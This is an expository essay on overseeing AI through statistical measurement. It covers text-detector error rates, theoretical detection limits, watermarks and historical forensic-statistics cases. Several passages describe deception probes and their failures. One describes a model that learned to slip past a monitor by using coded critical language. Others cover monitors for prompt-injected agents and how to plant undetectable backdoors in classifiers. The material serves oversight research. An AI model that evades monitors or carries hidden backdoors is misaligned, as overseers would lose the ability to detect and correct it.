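# Overseeing AI by Measurement When People Cannot See the Difference

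## What it means for a difference to be measurable but not visible

Overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what AI systems produce and do, so that people can correct or restrict a system or hold someone responsible for it. People do much of this checking by reading, as when a teacher goes through an essay or a developer looks over a sample of a chatbot's answers. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made reading less dependable because some properties of their output show up only in statistics.

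For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of a large sample of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, attribute the excess to authors using LLMs to write or edit their text. An editor who finds "these" in one abstract learns almost nothing about whether an LLM was used, since a third of abstracts would contain the word anyway. But across a month's abstracts, roughly 10,000 in this sample, chance moves the share by only about half a percentage point, so a 17-point gap is easy to detect.

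A *signature* is a statistical regularity that differs between two sources, whether or not a reader can notice it. An *instrument* is any procedure that turns outputs or a system's internal activity into a number that someone uses for oversight. A text detector, which scores how likely a text is to be machine-written, is an instrument, and so is a count of the word "these". The count is also an example of *distributional measurement*, which judges a source by the statistics of many outputs instead of by reading single ones. It supports a conclusion about biomedical publishing but not about any particular author.

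Whether to move such cases from human inspection to instruments depends largely on what the overseer wants to find out.

### Provenance, behaviour and internal state

An overseer may want to know who or what produced a text, for example when a university or journal questions who wrote an essay or a peer review. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether leading LLMs can tell from a single text, without web access. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, named the right developer for 98% of the texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2, also from Anthropic, named the reviewer behind 55% of some 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public.

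Some patterns in a source's behavior appear only over many outputs. A user normally sees just one of the many answers an LLM could have given. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of short biographies, each of a made-up historical figure, in which most of the figures were named "Elara". Somebody who asks once gets a plausible name and has no reason to object. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a similar pattern across 25 models, each of which wrote 50 metaphors about time. The 1,250 answers fell into two main clusters, a dominant one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Nothing is wrong with any single metaphor, so the sameness is visible only when many answers are compared.

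The internal state behind an output is the hardest thing to find out. A model that has the facts wrong and a model that carries the correct answer internally but outputs something else can produce the same false statement. Tools for telling these cases apart use *activations*, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes text. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that learns from activations to predict a property such as deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) attributes the interest in such tools to concern about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause false beliefs to achieve some outcome. A capable system of that kind might behave just like an honest one, in which case even careful reading of its outputs would not reveal the deception.

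Evidence on one of these questions seldom settles another. The excess of the word "these" is strong evidence about the behaviour of a whole literature, but very weak evidence about where any one abstract came from.

### Invisible to whom, and at what scale

Whether a difference is visible depends on who is looking. Lay readers are bad at recognizing machine-written prose. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-presentation texts with 50 to 52% accuracy, and other work in which training raised accuracy to only about 55%. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people rated news fragments on a scale from machine to human, and their ratings of machine-written and human-written items did not differ significantly. That result is weaker than it sounds, because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, leaving few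 human ones for comparison, and the models were GPT-4o and its contemporaries or predecessors.

Readers with the right experience are far better at spotting machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave the same 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, to two groups of readers. Four people who never used LLMs, or never used them for writing, caught 56.7% of the machine-written articles and also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five people who often wrote with LLMs caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3 to 4%, without any training from the researchers. They knew which words the model overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of a machine. Nine readers are too few to estimate how common this skill is, but their results show that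 the machine-written articles differed from the human ones in ways an experienced reader could see.

Statistical methods can find differences that a group of readers misses. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a Japanese web survey in which participants correctly identified human text in 31.5% of cases. Stylometry, which measures writing style mainly by how often common words appear, reached 99.8% on the same material.

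AI judges have changed fastest. Desai and colleagues gave the same 860 documents to models released over two and a half years and asked who had written the prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, from late 2026, was right 94% of the time. Such a judge estimates how much of a text AI produced, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it counts as an instrument. It also quotes the passages behind its estimate, which a person can then read. Inspection and measurement are therefore less distinct than the contrast between reader and detector suggests, at least where the signature lies in wording that someone can point to.

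A difference can also be hard to see because it only shows across many samples. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) observed that people are slow to say how two sets of texts differ, because finding the pattern may take hundreds of samples. People's attention runs out well before that. Participants in a study by Loth and colleagues improved over their first 15 to 20 items and got worse after about 30. Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who work with LLMs, who described sampling five to ten outputs at a time and finding the amount of text overwhelming. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, to look for rare behaviour.

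Better displays help with part of this. Reif and colleagues showed crowdworkers sets of outputs either as a plain list or as a graph that merges shared phrases. People were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets was more varied. But they were 6 to 10 points more accurate with the list on detailed questions about sets of 20 outputs, such as which name occurred most often.

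### The arithmetic of a flag

Using an instrument instead of a reader to make a judgement replaces an impression with error rates. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a text detector and flags every one that scores above a threshold. An LLM wrote 50 of the essays and students wrote the other 950.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Human-written | 19 | 931 | 950 |
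| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of true cases among everything examined, here 5%. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the instrument flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Recall means little without the false positive rate, since an instrument that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

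Of the 64 flagged essays, 45 (about 70%) are machine-written, so a flagged essay has about a 30% chance of being a student's own work, even though the false positive rate is only 2%. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, traces much confusion about detectors to the gap between these two numbers. The false positive rate is the share of student-written essays that get flagged, but an instructor with a flagged essay wants to know how likely it is that the student wrote it.

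The *likelihood ratio* connects the two. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For a flag in this example, it is 0.90 divided by 0.02, or 45. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* (Kallner, 2017) gives the rule used in medical laboratories, which is that the odds after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Before the test, the odds of machine authorship are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. After a flag, they are 45 to 19, which is the same 70%. If the LLM had written only 10 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would flag 9 of them and about 20 by students, so fewer than a third of its flags would be right.

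By the same rule, a single "these" is weak evidence of LLM editing. Even if every LLM-edited abstract contained the word, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 divided by 0.33, or about 3. The true ratio must be lower, and Kallner gives 3 as the usual minimum for a test to support a positive diagnosis.

Researchers often summarize an instrument's performance with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the instrument scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The university's essays form 47,500 pairs of one machine-written and one human text, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the detector scores the machine-written text higher.

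A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. Suppose that all 50 machine-written essays scored above 855 of the human ones and below the remaining 95. The AUROC would be 0.90, yet the university would have to wrongly flag 95 students before it caught one machine-written essay. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar problem in practice. A monitor read the activations of an LLM agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to predict whether the agent would obey malicious instructions planted in its input. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold fixed beforehand for 5% false alarms, it detected none of 38 true cases. Gao had set a minimum of 40 true cases and so treats the test as too small to be conclusive.

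The AUROC also stays the same when the base rate changes, even though the share of flags that are correct can change greatly. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools for predicting violence by released defendants, reports that with an AUROC of about 0.70, this share falls from roughly 70% to roughly 10% as the base rate goes from 50% to 3%.

Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false positive. Gao calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check becomes 40% per task when a harmless task goes through ten independent checks. A false positive rate therefore needs a unit, such as the essay, the paragraph or the whole task, and it should be the unit that somebody will act on.

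### Existence, detection and meaning

An overseer who trusts an instrument's result relies on three claims that are easy to confuse. The *existence* claim is that two sources differ statistically. The *detection* claim is that a particular instrument detects the difference, at a known false positive rate, on the kind of material the overseer has to judge. The *meaning* claim is that the difference indicates what the overseer thinks it does, such as machine authorship or a lie.

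*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) describes a case in which the three do not coincide. It examines collections of scientific texts that researchers use to test detectors. In three sets of abstracts from a preprint server, the human texts had mostly kept the line breaks of their source files, while most of the machine-written ones had come from an LLM as one unbroken block. This difference was so large that four formatting features, which contained no information about the words, separated the classes with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.997. In one set, a rule based only on the presence of a double space is 99% accurate.

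Whether the formatting cue was detected depended on the instrument. Some language models discard extra spaces and line breaks when they split text into units, so a detector that uses one of them cannot pick up the cue. One public detector of ChatGPT text did rely on it. Voznyuk and Grabovoy re-wrapped machine-written abstracts to match the human format without changing a word. Beyond the flips caused by a placebo edit, this flipped 42 to 58% of the detector's correct verdicts to "human", though the detector had caught fewer than half of the machine-written abstracts before the change. The cue came from how someone had assembled the files and had no connection with authorship.

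Signatures in the wording can also mislead. Several early detectors relied on how predictable a text is to a language model. Machine-written prose tends to be predictable, but so does the prose of people who write in a second language with a narrower vocabulary. The signal, as Schnell puts it, can be real "without its cause being unique". Schnell also explains that an accusation must establish that the text statistically resembles a kind of source, then what a particular person did, and then that this broke a rule. Each step needs its own evidence. Having an LLM correct the grammar of an essay may break the rules of one course but not another, so no statistic of the essay can show whether the student broke a rule.

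For internal states, the claim about what a measured difference means is the weakest of the three. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes that learned to tell honest from deceptive instructions. In a control test, the model's responses stated nothing that could be true or false, so they could not be lies, yet the probes still separated the two kinds of instruction. Their high AUROC reflected the instructions the model had read rather than whether it was lying.

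Smith and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the labels themselves. In one of their examples, a model learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues think it unclear whether a deception detector should flag this, because it could be a plan to conceal information or merely a trained reflex. Recall and the false positive rate can be calculated only if somebody already knows which cases are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have examples of strategic deception that they can label with that confidence.

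## Theory: when a difference can be measured at all

Whether two sources of text can be told apart is partly a mathematical question, and the answer applies to every possible detector. The theory treats a source, such as human students or an LLM, as a probability distribution over all possible texts. An event is anything that is either true or false of a text, such as containing the word "these". The *total variation distance* (TV) between two sources is the largest difference between an event's probability under one source and its probability under the other. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

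### The ceiling for a single text

A detector's flag is also an event. Its probability is the recall for machine-written texts and the false positive rate for human ones, so these two rates can never differ by more than TV:

recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

The university's detector from the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, could exist only if the two kinds of essay were at least 0.88 apart.

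Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this inequality into a limit on the AUROC. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The inequality keeps this curve on or below a line that starts at a height of TV and rises at 45 degrees until recall reaches 1. The area under that line gives the bound:

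AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.68, and an AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Schnell states the limit as an error rate. If half of the texts come from each source, even a detector that knows both distributions exactly will misjudge a share of ½(1 − TV), which is 40% at a TV of 0.2. More computing power or training data cannot lower that figure, because the texts don't contain the information needed to do better.

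Better imitation lowers the ceiling on detection because it increases the overlap between LLM and human text. If an LLM produces a certain essay about as often as students do, the essay is no evidence of which wrote it, and this is true of more essays as imitation improves. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) concludes that detection works only until models come close enough to human text, and describes this convergence as the goal of LLM training.

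Sadasivan and colleagues assume, rather than prove in their theorem, that models are converging on human text. They support this assumption with two experiments. In one, they trained small neural networks on artificial three-word sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and larger networks came closer to the source. In the other, they compared text from four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with text from the web. Real text has too many possible sequences for a direct estimate, so they merged the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated distance shrank as the models grew.

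The second experiment is weak evidence because merging words discards most of what could distinguish two texts. The distance that remains is only a lower bound on the true distance, and it can shrink while the true distance grows. Developers also train chatbots to do more than imitate. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a model built to help people write better may have a different distribution from theirs for that reason. The accuracy of the best AI judges in late 2026 suggests that the gap has not closed for ordinary prose.

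The bound can limit detection for some people's writing even when the LLM's text differs widely from other people's. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the human text in the comparison can come from one person or a group. If an LLM writes much like one group, the total variation distance (TV) between its text and the group's is small, and any detector must either flag many of the group's own texts or miss many of the model's.

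### What many texts add

Suppose a feature, such as a turn of phrase, occurs in 30% of texts from source A and 40% of texts from source B, and the sources are otherwise identical. TV is then 0.10, and the upper bound on AUROC is 0.595. Scoring texts by this feature alone gives an AUROC of 0.55. In a random pair of one text from each source, only the B text has the feature 28% of the time, and both or neither have it 54% of the time. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.28 + 0.54/2 = 0.55.

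A text with the feature has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 divided by 0.30, or 1.33, in favor of B. A text without it has a ratio of 0.60 divided by 0.70, or 0.86, which slightly favors A. A single text is weak evidence either way, but the ratios of independent texts multiply, so their logarithms add. Measured in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms, a text with the feature adds 0.288 and a text without it subtracts 0.154. If the texts come from B, 40% of them have the feature on average, so the average gain is 0.0226 nats per text.

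After 500 texts the total is about 11.3 nats. Starting from even odds, that makes B the source by roughly 80,000 to 1.

| Independent texts from B | Odds for B if exactly 40% have the feature | AUROC of a count of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 to 1 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 10 to 1 | 0.93 |
| 250 | 280 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 80,000 to 1 | above 0.999 |

Individual batches vary widely around these figures. Two thirds of batches of 500 from B would give odds between about 600 to 1 and 10 million to 1. About one batch in a hundred would contain the feature fewer than 175 times and so point to A.

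Chakraborty and colleagues proved in general that any fixed difference between two sources, however small, becomes detectable with enough independent texts. They replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that an overseer often has many texts to go on, such as all the posts from one social media account. With *n* independent texts, detectability depends on the TV between whole batches, which approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows.

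Their proof works by counting. Some event has probabilities that differ by the full TV, here written δ. The overseer counts how many of the *n* texts satisfy it and sets the cutoff halfway between the two expected counts. In the example that is 35%, or 175 texts out of 500. A standard inequality then limits the chance of error in each direction to at most e^(−nδ²/2). From this Chakraborty and colleagues derive the number of texts that suffices for a target AUROC:

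n ≥ (1/δ²) × ln(2 / (1 − target AUROC))

For a δ of 0.10 and a target of 0.99, this comes to 530 texts. The number grows as 1/δ², so a difference one tenth the size needs a hundred times as many texts. The theorem states this as the number of texts "required", but the proof shows only that it is enough. The count in the example reaches 0.99 with about 240.

The derivation also assumes, without proof, that the best possible detector always reaches the AUROC bound. Chakraborty and colleagues prove only that this detector achieves the lowest possible sum of the two error rates at one threshold. The 30%/40% case is a counterexample, because the feature is the only difference between the sources and its AUROC is 0.55, below the bound of 0.595. Sadasivan and colleagues had shown that specially constructed pairs of distributions reach the bound. Without the assumption, the same argument still shows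 that enough texts will reveal any fixed difference, and it guarantees an AUROC of 0.99 at about 920 texts.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea with a simple classifier that distinguishes human-written from machine-written passages. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. If the scores were bell-shaped and the passages independent, adding the two scores would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81, so something besides the extra passage probably contributed.

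A longer text can help in the same way as more texts, since each sentence may add evidence. The average gain of 0.0226 nats is an example of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how poorly one distribution predicts another. Under Pinsker's inequality, which *Uncertainty in Authorship* uses, TV is at most the square root of half this divergence, so TV must vanish if the divergence does. But the divergence between whole texts is a sum over all their words, so a model that has converged closely on human writing word by word can still be far from it over a long document. Schnell cautions that the formula for the best possible error does not by itself guarantee that the error approaches zero as a text gets longer.

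### Independence

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the texts are independent given their source, meaning that once the source is fixed, whether one text has the feature doesn't affect the probability that the next one does. Texts by the same author are not independent in this sense because authors have habits.

In an extreme case, 30% of human account holders use the feature in every post and the others never do, while 40% of LLM-run accounts have standing instructions that produce it every time. The rates across all posts are still 30% and 40%. An overseer who finds the feature in all 500 posts from one account has learned only that the account always uses it, so the likelihood ratio is still 1.33. If the overseer treated the posts as independent, they would multiply 500 ratios of 1.33 together and get a ratio with more than 60 digits.

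Real habits are weaker than this, but they cause the same kind of error. The overseer has much less evidence than the number of texts suggests and is far too confident.

A shared prompt causes a related problem. If an LLM answers the same question 500 times, the answers are independent of one another given the question. They are evidence of how the model answers that question, but they are not 500 independent samples of its writing in general, because the question influenced all of them. If an essay topic encourages the feature, students may use it 40% of the time too. Comparing their essays with a general human rate of 30% would then wrongly suggest that the machine wrote them, and collecting more essays on the topic would make that conclusion look more certain.

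Sadasivan and colleagues objected to the many-texts argument. They wrote that sentences in a document are often correlated, and that a teacher can hardly ask a student for several essays to run through a detector.

Chakraborty and colleagues offer a second theorem for dependent texts. It divides the texts into groups, such as passages on one topic, that are independent of each other. Within a group, a number ρ between 0 and 1 measures how much the earlier texts determine what to expect from the next one. They conclude that any difference can still be detected with enough additional texts, but the proof works only if the dependence is small compared with the difference. With groups of ten texts and a TV of 0.10, ρ has to stay below about 0.06. When ρ is larger, many independent groups might still reveal the difference, but this theorem does not show that they would. An overseer whose texts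 all come from one author may also have only one group.

Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often each source produces the feature. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that a detector's designer can query an LLM as often as necessary to learn what its writing is like, but usually has no earlier writing by the student whose essay is in question. The paper compares this with verifying a text's authorship without reference samples from the supposed author, a problem long known to be difficult in stylometry.

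### Differences that no feasible test can find

The theorems so far concern the information in the texts and ignore the work of extracting it, which can be prohibitive. LLMs choose their words with a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure that expands a short starting value, the seed, into numbers that look random. For a given prompt, a model can therefore produce only as many different answers as there are seeds, and a person is extremely unlikely to write any of them word for word. Sadasivan and colleagues report other researchers' objection that this puts the TV between human and machine text close to 1, which would make the AUROC bound useless.

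Sadasivan and colleagues accepted the point about TV but replied that no practical detector can exploit it, because the detector would have to work out which texts some seed could produce. They defined a computational version of TV that counts only events a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the generator is good, the original bound still holds for such programs, apart from a negligible correction.

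Christ, Gunn and Zamir showed in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) how to create a hidden difference deliberately. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern added to a model's output so that a matching test can find it. Their simplest scheme uses a secret key to turn any answer into a string of, say, ten random-looking bits. The model generates answers until one has bits that are all zero, which takes about a thousand attempts on average. Anyone with the key can then check whether a text's bits are all zero, which is always true of a marked text and happens by chance in about one in a thousand unmarked texts.

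For a given key, the marked and unmarked answers are therefore at least 0.999 apart in TV, compared with 0.10 in the worked example. They look the same to anyone without the key, because the way the key is used to select answers has no recognizable connection to their content. Christ and colleagues' main scheme avoids drawing answers repeatedly. The model writes normally until its text contains enough randomness, then uses that stretch together with the key to make its later choices. As far as anyone without the key can tell, every word keeps its original probability.

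Under this guarantee, an outsider can send any prompts, adapt them to earlier answers and compare the results with the original model's, but will still do only negligibly better than guessing at whether the watermark is present. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, notes that the marked text must therefore be as good as the unmarked text by any measure a computer can calculate efficiently, because a difference on such a measure would expose the watermark.

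The result rests on several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist.
- The outsider does not have the key and is limited to polynomial time, which also limits the number of queries.
- The answer contains enough randomness for the key holder to find the mark. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in the conference version of *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, explain that a predictable answer comes up so often that any change in its probability would be noticeable. A question with only one natural answer therefore leaves no room for a watermark.

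The limit on computing time is essential, because Christ and colleagues also prove that an outsider with unlimited time could expose any such watermark from a moderate number of answers by trying every possible key. By the formula in their proof, about 2,600 answers would be enough for a 128-bit key if nearly every answer is marked, but the outsider would have to test about 3 × 10³⁸ keys. This is consistent with the theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues, since the answers contain ample evidence of the difference but an outsider lacks the computing time to find it. The same approach extends to other media. *Reject and Report* (2026) proves that an image watermark is undetectable, assuming secure encryption and a secure pseudorandom generator.

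A model's developer can also hide a difference in behavior. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key reverse the decision by slightly altering an application. It could then sell approvals to applicants, who might need to change only the last digits of the amount they request.

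One construction works for any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and if so gives whatever answer the company wants. Assuming that one-way functions exist, nobody without the key can feasibly find a single input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, so the bank would not discover the change by testing applications. This guarantee covers only testing by queries, and an inspector who reads the program might well notice the signature check.

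Another construction cannot be detected even by inspecting all of the network's weights and training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company tampers only with those numbers, which look like ordinary random draws except that they fall into regularly spaced bands along one secret direction. Adding the secret to an input reverses the classification. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time test can distinguish the tampered network from an untampered one, provided that no efficient algorithm solves certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The guarantee for a version that uses another simple network depends on there being no efficient way to find a sparse pattern in noisy data.

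Both of these networks have a single hidden layer and are far simpler than an LLM. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that networks normally undergo. The result still refutes the general claim that complete access to a model is enough to find whatever someone has hidden in it. For cases like the bank's, they suggest safeguards that don't depend on detection. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company ran the agreed procedure, though this wouldn't help if the bank also relies on the company to design the procedure.

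Someone who holds a key designed each of these differences to be hard to find. The proofs do not imply that accidental differences, such as an LLM's preference for certain words, are hidden in the same way.

### Distance and cause

Total variation distance measures how much two sources differ, for whatever reason. It would be large for the abstracts Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined even if they differed only in line breaks and spaces.

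A likelihood ratio also compares only the sources that somebody thought to include. In the worked example, 500 texts typically favored B over A by 80,000 to 1. Suppose that A is a sample of native English speakers and B is an LLM, but the texts come from people writing in a second language, who use the feature 40% of the time, as the LLM does. The ratio will typically still be 80,000 to 1 in favor of the LLM. The calculation is correct, because the LLM matches these texts far better than the native speakers do, but it would be wrong to conclude that the LLM wrote them.

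## Casework: forensic statistics and authorship analysis

Historians and courts drew conclusions from measured differences long before LLMs existed. The measurements in these cases were mostly accurate, but people often had poor grounds for the claims about a person that they based on them.

### The disputed Federalist Papers

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote the Federalist Papers, a series of anonymous newspaper essays, in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Lists attributed to Hamilton and to Madison disagree about who wrote 12 of the essays. The two men wrote in the same ornate style, and their sentences average almost the same length, 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison.

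Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, looked for words that Hamilton and Madison used at different rates whatever the subject. "War" was no use because anyone writing about the army uses it often. Function words such as "by", "to" and "upon" depend much less on the topic. The best word was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

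To turn a count into evidence, they needed the probability of that count under each author. The simplest formula is the Poisson distribution, which applies to rare events that occur at a steady average rate. If a paper of a given length should contain a word *m* times on average, the probability of finding it *x* times is:

e^(−m) × m^x / x!

In one of their simplified examples, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times. A 2,000-word paper should contain it 0.5 times on average if Hamilton wrote it and once if Madison did. If the word appears four times, the formula gives a probability of 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison, a likelihood ratio of about 10 in Madison's favor. A reader who had thought the two equally likely should now favor Madison by about 10 to 1, but a historian who had started at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favor Hamilton by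 about 100 to 1.

The final calculation multiplied the ratios for 30 words. Mosteller and Wallace estimated the rates from about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison, which included only 26 uses of "also" by Hamilton and 80 by Madison. They had picked many of the words because the rates looked different, and some of that difference was bound to be luck. To allow for this, they moved the estimated rates closer together, from 0.28 and 0.70 per thousand words to 0.31 and 0.67 for "also".

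A simpler analysis in the same work shows how much such luck can matter. Mosteller and Wallace chose words and weights using about half of the papers of known authorship, and on those papers the two authors' scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart. On the other half, the gap shrank to 4.5, though the scores still did not overlap.

Mosteller and Wallace found that the odds favored Madison as the author of all 12 disputed papers. After they corrected for known exaggerations in the method, the weakest odds were 80 to 1 for No. 55, followed by 800 to 1 for No. 56. The uncorrected odds for most of the others were in the millions, but the two warned against taking such figures at face value. Hamilton could have drafted a paper that Madison then heavily revised, or someone could have made a mistake in the calculation. They wrote that even thousands to one may be too extreme once a reader allows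 for such events.

Small changes to a text also matter more than one would expect from such huge odds. The newspaper version of No. 58 contained one "upon" that was missing from the later edition Mosteller and Wallace had used. Restoring it cut the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16, though they remained in the millions.

The problem suited the method unusually well. Historical evidence had already narrowed the candidates to two men, so the comparison was unlikely to leave out the real author. Both had also left much undisputed writing of a similar kind from roughly the same period.

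### Cusum charts in British courts

Defense lawyers in Britain and Ireland began using a different kind of authorship test around 1990 to challenge confessions. Andrew Morton, who devised it, held that each person uses certain kinds of words at a constant rate, in speech as well as in writing. A typical "habit" was using words that have two or three letters or begin with a vowel. If police officers had added sentences to a suspect's statement, the rate should change where the added sentences began.

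Morton looked for the change on a cumulative sum, or *cusum*, chart. The analyst subtracts the average sentence length from the length of each sentence and plots a running total of the differences. Sentences of 10, 20 and 30 words average 20, so the running total goes −10, −10, 0. The analyst then does the same with the number of habit words in each sentence. Counts of 4, 8 and 12 give −4, −4, 0, which has the same shape once the scales are adjusted. If the middle sentence had only two habit words, the totals would be −2, −6, 0 and the lines would separate. Morton judged the separation by eye and took a clear one as a sign of a second author.

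Holmes and Tweedie (1995), in *Forensic Stylometry*, report that the technique was vital in persuading judges in London in 1991 that Tommy McCrossen's conviction was wrong. Lawyers also used it in trials in Leicester and Dublin.

Its supporters offered dozens of examples in which it appeared to work. Independent researchers then tried it on texts whose authors they knew, and Holmes and Tweedie's review of these tests found no support for it. The psychologist David Canter measured how closely the two lines agreed on more than a hundred charts, using a fixed cutoff for a mismatch. He found mismatches in 48% of the texts by one author and 35% of those he had assembled from several. A mismatch therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.35 divided by 0.48, or about 0.7, which makes it slight evidence against a second author. A research assistant sympathetic to Morton, who judged the charts by eye without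 knowing their origin, called 62 to 68% of them mixed, whether the texts had one author or several.

Part of the problem was the chart itself. The running totals must return to zero at the end, and if sentence lengths are independent, the variance after *i* of *n* sentences is proportional to *i*(1 − *i*/*n*). Chance alone therefore produces the widest swings near the middle. Holmes and Tweedie simulated a text of 25 sentences and halved the habit rate in five of them. The lines separated clearly when the change was near the start, but hardly at all when it was near the end.

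Analysts also had a lot of freedom. Morton and a colleague independently analyzed the same document and left out different sentences. Chart scales also varied, so the same gap could look large or small.

In 1993, Hilton and Holmes tried to replace the visual judgment with a calculation. Their weighted cusum compares the number of habit words in each sentence with the number expected for a sentence of that length. A standard significance test then compares the rates in two texts. In 18 tests on samples from thrillers and a children's book, judging by eye gave the right answer 5 times and the weighted version 8 times. On samples from the Federalist Papers, the weighted version was right in 14 of 30 cases.

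Hilton and Holmes also paired whole novels by Jane Austen, with the use of words that begin with a vowel as the habit. The test correctly indicated a single author for only half of the pairs. More text makes a stable habit easier to measure, but Austen's rate changed even within *Mansfield Park*. A more objective calculation could not fix the technique, because it relied on a constant habit that did not exist.

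### The FBI's bullet-lead comparisons

In bullet-lead analysis, the measurements were much better than the conclusions drawn from them. When investigators had no gun to test, or a bullet was too damaged to show useful marks, the FBI compared the bullet's chemistry with that of ammunition belonging to a suspect. Examiners measured seven elements, including antimony, tin and copper. For each element in each bullet, they calculated a range of two standard deviations on either side of the average. They declared two bullets "analytically indistinguishable" if their ranges overlapped for all seven elements.

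The FBI asked for an outside assessment in 2002. The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) judged the measuring technique to be the best available and the choice of elements appropriate. It recommended better statistical tests for declaring a match. It also judged the FBI's estimated false match rate of 1 in 2,500 to be poorly supported. The FBI had selected the data from a larger collection and had no outside testing program to measure how often its laboratory made mistakes.

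The more serious problem was interpreting a match. American manufacturers make most bullets from recycled lead, often from car batteries, and may add scrap to the melt during production. They also mix bullets from different batches in storage bins, so a single box can contain bullets of as many as 14 compositions. The National Research Council calculated that one uniform volume of lead could yield from 12,000 to 35 million .22 caliber bullets. At 50 to a box, that is enough for 240 to 700,000 boxes. Nobody had usable data on where those boxes went, or knew how often separate volumes of lead happened to have the same composition.

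FBI examiners nevertheless testified to juries about whether bullets came from the same box. In the Texas case *State v. Earhart*, an examiner said that bullets with indistinguishable compositions typically come from the same box, adding "that is the case that we have here". According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI's Crime Scene Bullet Analysis Test Flawed*, this testimony played a key role in convicting the defendant, whom the state later executed. The same examiner estimated the chance that two .22 caliber bullets came from the same batch at 0.000025%, "give or take a zero", but then acknowledged that he had not accounted for the different types of .22 bullet.

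The National Research Council concluded that an examiner could properly say a match made it more likely that two bullets came from the same uniform volume of lead. The available data did not support saying that a bullet came from a particular box. An expert also could not give the probability that the bullet came from the defendant, because this depended on the missing sales data.

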